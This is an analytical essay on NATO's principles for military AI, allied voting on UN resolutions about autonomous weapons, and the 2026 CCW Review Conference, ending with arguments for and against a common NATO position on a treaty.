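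More recently, NATO has emphasized speed. The allies agreed in 2025 to adopt new technological products generally within 24 months. At their July 2026 summit, they added a package to help companies find capital and factories. NATO mentions neither the principles nor the standard in its text on the package. Since the package is mostly about finance and manufacturing, the omission is only weak evidence that the principles have lost importance.

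### A common line on public distrust

NATO warns in the summary of its 2022 Autonomy Implementation Plan that adversaries may use disinformation to create "public distrust of the military use of autonomous systems" in allied societies, and states that allies "will seek to prevent and counter any such efforts". NATO's 2021 AI strategy has a similar passage about AI in general.

This collective stance shows that the allies see public opinion on these systems as a security matter. It is aimed at hostile states, but many people in allied countries oppose autonomous weapons for their own reasons. The summary does not explain how governments would distinguish these critics from hostile states. Another of its goals is for the public to trust the alliance to use autonomous systems responsibly, which would require answering honest critics as well as exposing false stories.

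The plan also applies the six principles to autonomous systems that use AI. NATO undertakes to align with guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons that the CCW's parties endorsed in 2019. These affirm that humanitarian law applies fully to such weapons and that the CCW is an appropriate framework for discussing them. These commitments do not specify whether allies should support a treaty on such weapons or what it should ban.

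### Are the principles too general?

Critics found the Declaration weak from the start. Gizmodo's headline was *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* (2023). They have some grounds, because three of NATO's six principles and six of the Declaration's ten measures depend on the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", which each government interprets for itself. According to the article in the *American Journal of International Law*, many states and campaign groups reject this whole approach and want binding rules on autonomous weapons instead. Depp supports the Declaration but writes that talking only to governments that already agree is "simply writing down an existing norm". This concern applies even more to NATO's principles, which cover only allies.

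The usual reply is that the principles are a starting point for working together. NATO says they are meant to let allied forces use AI systems jointly, and a vague principle that every ally accepts may be more useful for that than a strict one that a few reject. Johnson told Breaking Defense that if two countries test AI in compatible ways, one may be able to accept a model the other has already certified without repeating the whole process. Kahn makes a related argument for the Declaration, comparing it to Cold War confidence-building measures, such as the Washington-Moscow hotline, which reduced the risk of accidental war by reinforcing one another.

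The reply is reasonable, but it depends on details that the principles leave out. Two allies can both promise "appropriate" testing and still not trust each other's results. To trust them, they need a shared testing method, which the certification standard was supposed to help provide.

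## UN votes and statements: why NATO has no common position on autonomous weapons

The allies disagree about whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, which is the most likely reason NATO has no position on one. In the First Committee on 6 November 2025, 29 allies voted for a resolution on these weapons, Poland and Türkiye abstained, and the United States voted against. The same day, the committee approved a resolution on military AI in general, which every ally except the United States had sponsored.

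### Four votes on autonomous weapons

The First Committee has adopted a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) contains the official roll call for 2025. Campaigners for a treaty have published vote totals for the other years, beginning with Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*.

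| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Source | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | Stop Killer Robots | 152 for |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | Stop Killer Robots | 166 for |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | United Nations | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining |
| 2026 | 163 for | Stop Killer Robots | – |

Small changes in these totals mean little, because delegations miss votes. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* reports that in 2024 five more states, including Botswana and Grenada, voted yes in the full Assembly than in the committee.

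The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions but against the 2025 resolution, as did Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Türkiye abstained in both 2023 and 2025. The 2026 total is seven higher than the 2025 total, but this does not show whether any of the three dissenting allies changed position.

The United States, Iran and Russia asked for votes on the 2025 text, including on individual paragraphs, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*, a record kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The paragraph votes are more informative than the final one. On the paragraph noting calls for a binding instrument, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Türkiye abstained, and the United States voted against. The other 26 allies, including Britain, France and Germany, voted in favour.

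The United States supported only parts of the resolution. It voted for several introductory paragraphs and for the first of the operative paragraphs, which set out what the Assembly wants. Türkiye abstained on all of these. Poland voted for the third operative paragraph but abstained on the resolution as a whole. Latvia, Lithuania and Romania abstained on that paragraph but supported the resolution. The group of hesitant allies therefore changed from one vote to the next.

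Fear of Russia may explain some of the hesitation. In 2025 Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, along with Estonia and Finland, decided to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because of the threat from Russia, which never joined it. A government that has just left one weapons ban for that reason is likely to be wary of another. But Estonia and Finland voted for the paragraph on a binding instrument, so fear of Russia cannot be the whole explanation. Türkiye's large exports of armed drones may have influenced its votes, though that too is an inference.

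### The resolution on AI in the military domain

The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two REAIM summits, introduced a separate resolution on military AI in 2024 and a second version in 2025. The committee approved the 2025 version by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The 31 NATO allies that sponsored it included Poland and Türkiye. The United States voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

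The resolution attracts support partly because it commits governments to little, so both those that want a treaty and those that hope to avoid one can back it. Its main new element was three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026. The Dutch delegate who introduced it promised a "step by step approach" and said the sponsors did "not presume a fixed endpoint", according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025).

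Russia's delegate called the text an "exclusively Western approach" and complained that it promoted the REAIM summits. That description does not fit the sponsors well, since they include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Pakistan. Iran's delegate objected to the idea of "responsible" use as ambiguous and selective.

The Russian delegate went through the draft paragraph by paragraph, which makes the American votes easier to interpret. The United States:

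- cast the only vote against each of two paragraphs on how international law, including human rights law, applies to military AI;
- abstained on two paragraphs about responsible use, although "responsible" is in the title of its own Political Declaration;
- abstained on a paragraph referring to the REAIM summits, three months before it declined to endorse the A Coruña document.

The first of these matters most for NATO. The alliance's principle of lawfulness, which the United States accepted in 2021, refers to human rights law "as applicable". This is weaker than a general statement that the law applies, but the votes suggest that allies might find it hard to agree today even on NATO's existing principles.

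A third resolution in 2025, on AI in nuclear weapons command systems, was more divisive. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. France was among the nine states that opposed it in the full Assembly, according to a United Nations press release.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties had to decide in November 2026 what should follow the Group of Governmental Experts, whose mandate was running out. In early September the Group, under its Dutch chair, agreed on a text by consensus, as the Dutch foreign minister announced in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). By then 76 states, 70 of them parties to the treaty, had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the Group's draft elements, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*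 (2026) by the monitoring project Automated Decision Research. Those 70 were more than half of the parties, but the parties needed consensus.

The allies mostly spoke for themselves in these talks. At least nine were among the most active countries in the March session: Canada, France, Italy, Norway, Spain, Sweden, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Before the Review Conference of 16 to 21 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Belgium was the only NATO member among them. The United States instead proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding one.

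Accounts of the conference disagree about whether Britain, France and Germany favoured a non-binding agreement or were willing to negotiate with the legal form left open. Their votes a year earlier fit the second account better. All three supported the 2025 resolution, in which the Assembly called on the CCW's parties to complete elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", as Stop Killer Robots summarised it. They also voted for the paragraph noting calls for a binding instrument, though this did not amount to joining those calls, and none of the three co-sponsored Belgium's proposal. They were probably open to negotiations without being committed to a treaty.

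Türkiye appears more cautious. It abstained on the 2025 resolution and on the paragraph about a binding instrument, but sponsored the resolution on military AI. This suggests that it does not generally object to discussing military AI at the UN but is more reluctant about rules for autonomous weapons.

The conference ended early on Saturday after a night of negotiation. The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but did not commit themselves to binding rules, ABC News reported. The instrument's legal form is therefore still undecided. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, called the result a mandate to begin drafting and a significant step forward, while campaigners called it the lowest common denominator. Both descriptions are fair. Delegates can now draft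 an instrument, which goes further than the Group's old task of formulating elements for one, but a state that opposes a treaty has conceded nothing and can still block one in 2028.

Nearly 100 countries had spoken in favor of negotiating a binding ban, and Ziegler names the United States among the opponents of a mandate for such negotiations. Activists also blamed Russia, according to ABC News. NATO's largest member was therefore on the same side as the alliance's main adversary, while Belgium, also a NATO member, supported negotiations.

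Russia also tried to limit when observers could speak, including the EU, on which most European allies rely for joint statements.

### When NATO did speak about a weapons treaty

NATO has taken a collective position on a UN weapons treaty before. In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans its parties from having, using or hosting such weapons. The Netherlands was the only ally to take part in the negotiations, and it voted against the treaty. On 20 September, the day the treaty opened for signature, the North Atlantic Council stated that the allies could not support it. The Council repeated its opposition in December 2020, shortly before the treaty entered into force.

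NATO had no vote in those negotiations either, and the Council already worked by consensus, but it still published its view from Brussels. NATO can therefore comment on a conference's discussions without having a seat there.

The main difference was that the allies agreed. They still vote together on some nuclear questions, as the 2025 roll calls show. The table compares those votes with the same committee's votes on AI and autonomous weapons.

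| First Committee text, 2025 | Allies in favour | Allies abstaining | Allies against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear disarmament (proposed by Myanmar) | None | None | All 32 |
| Military AI | 31 sponsored it | None | United States |
| Autonomous weapons, whole resolution | 29 | Poland, Türkiye | United States |
| Autonomous weapons, paragraph noting calls for a binding instrument | 26 | Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Türkiye | United States |

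The Council also had an easier task in 2017, when the allies only had to reject a finished treaty and restate a policy they already shared. There is no finished treaty on autonomous weapons, and 26 allies have voted for a paragraph that at least acknowledges the case for one. In a joint statement, the allies would have to describe what they want.

### What explains the silence

NATO officials do not seem to have publicly explained why the alliance has no common position on autonomous weapons. NATO's absence from the talks, its consensus rule and the allies' votes are all on record, but any claim that one of them is the cause is an inference.

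The weakest explanation for the lack of a common position is that NATO is outside the talks. This explains why there are no NATO working papers in Geneva, but the North Atlantic Council can still comment from outside, as it did in its nuclear statements.

NATO's consensus rule matters more, but only because the allies disagree. A common position would have to satisfy both Belgium, which wants to negotiate binding rules, and the United States, which has voted against even noting calls for them. It is also possible that no ally has proposed a common position, since an ally that expects an American objection has little reason to circulate a draft.

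Disagreement among the allies is the best-supported explanation for NATO's silence, but it does not easily account for 2023, when NATO was also silent even though every ally except Türkiye voted for the resolution. That first resolution was easier to support, however, because its main practical step was to have the Secretary-General collect governments' views. The United States could vote for that and still prefer non-binding rules, so much of the disagreement that became visible in 2025 probably already existed in 2023.

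Coordination through the EU reduces the need for a NATO position. The EU includes 23 of the 32 allies, as well as Austria and Ireland, which are among the strongest supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons. By contrast, the EU could not have taken NATO's line on the nuclear ban treaty, because Austria, Ireland and Malta joined it. The EU does not fully replace NATO, though, because nine allies, including Britain, Türkiye and the United States, are outside it, and its members do not always vote together on autonomous weapons. The EU also made no statement on either AI resolution when the First Committee voted in 2025. Britain explained its vote on autonomous weapons on behalf of a "group of states", according to Reaching Critical Will, so allies also coordinate in smaller groups that belong to neither organisation.

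The last explanation is that NATO exists to defend its members, not to negotiate weapons law. This is true, but the Council did speak up about the nuclear ban, which was also weapons law, because nuclear deterrence is central to NATO's defence strategy and an ally that joined the ban could no longer take full part in that deterrence. Nothing in NATO's shared strategy has so far depended on autonomous weapons in the same way, which makes the subject less urgent for the Council and probably explains why no ally has pressed for a statement despite the obstacles.

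Disagreement among allies about a treaty therefore seems to be the main reason NATO has no common position, since it decides by consensus. Allies can accept this more easily because those in the EU can express a position there, and because there is no urgent defence interest in having a NATO one.

### Should NATO have a position?

The best argument for a common position is that allies fight together. If some of them join a binding instrument in 2028 or later and others do not, a joint force could include soldiers whose governments forbid a weapon that the unit beside them is using. NATO countries already face this problem with cluster munitions, which many of them have banned and the United States has not. It would be easier to agree in advance on how such forces operate than to improvise during a war, and the allies could start from the six principles and the Autonomy Implementation Plan.

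The best argument against a common NATO position is that it would probably be weaker than what most allies already support, because every ally would have to accept it. Belgium would have to agree to a text that the United States could also accept, and other governments might then treat that text as the limit of what NATO countries would agree to. A NATO statement could also make the talks look like a contest between blocs. Russia already dismisses responsible use as a Western idea, and a separate NATO position would not have helped a Dutch chair trying to broker a text among 128 countries.

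For now, the second argument seems stronger on the question of a treaty. It is weaker against a narrower agreement on how allies with different legal obligations would operate together. Allies would not have to agree on whether a treaty is a good idea, and the Council could negotiate the narrower agreement without taking a side in the Geneva talks.
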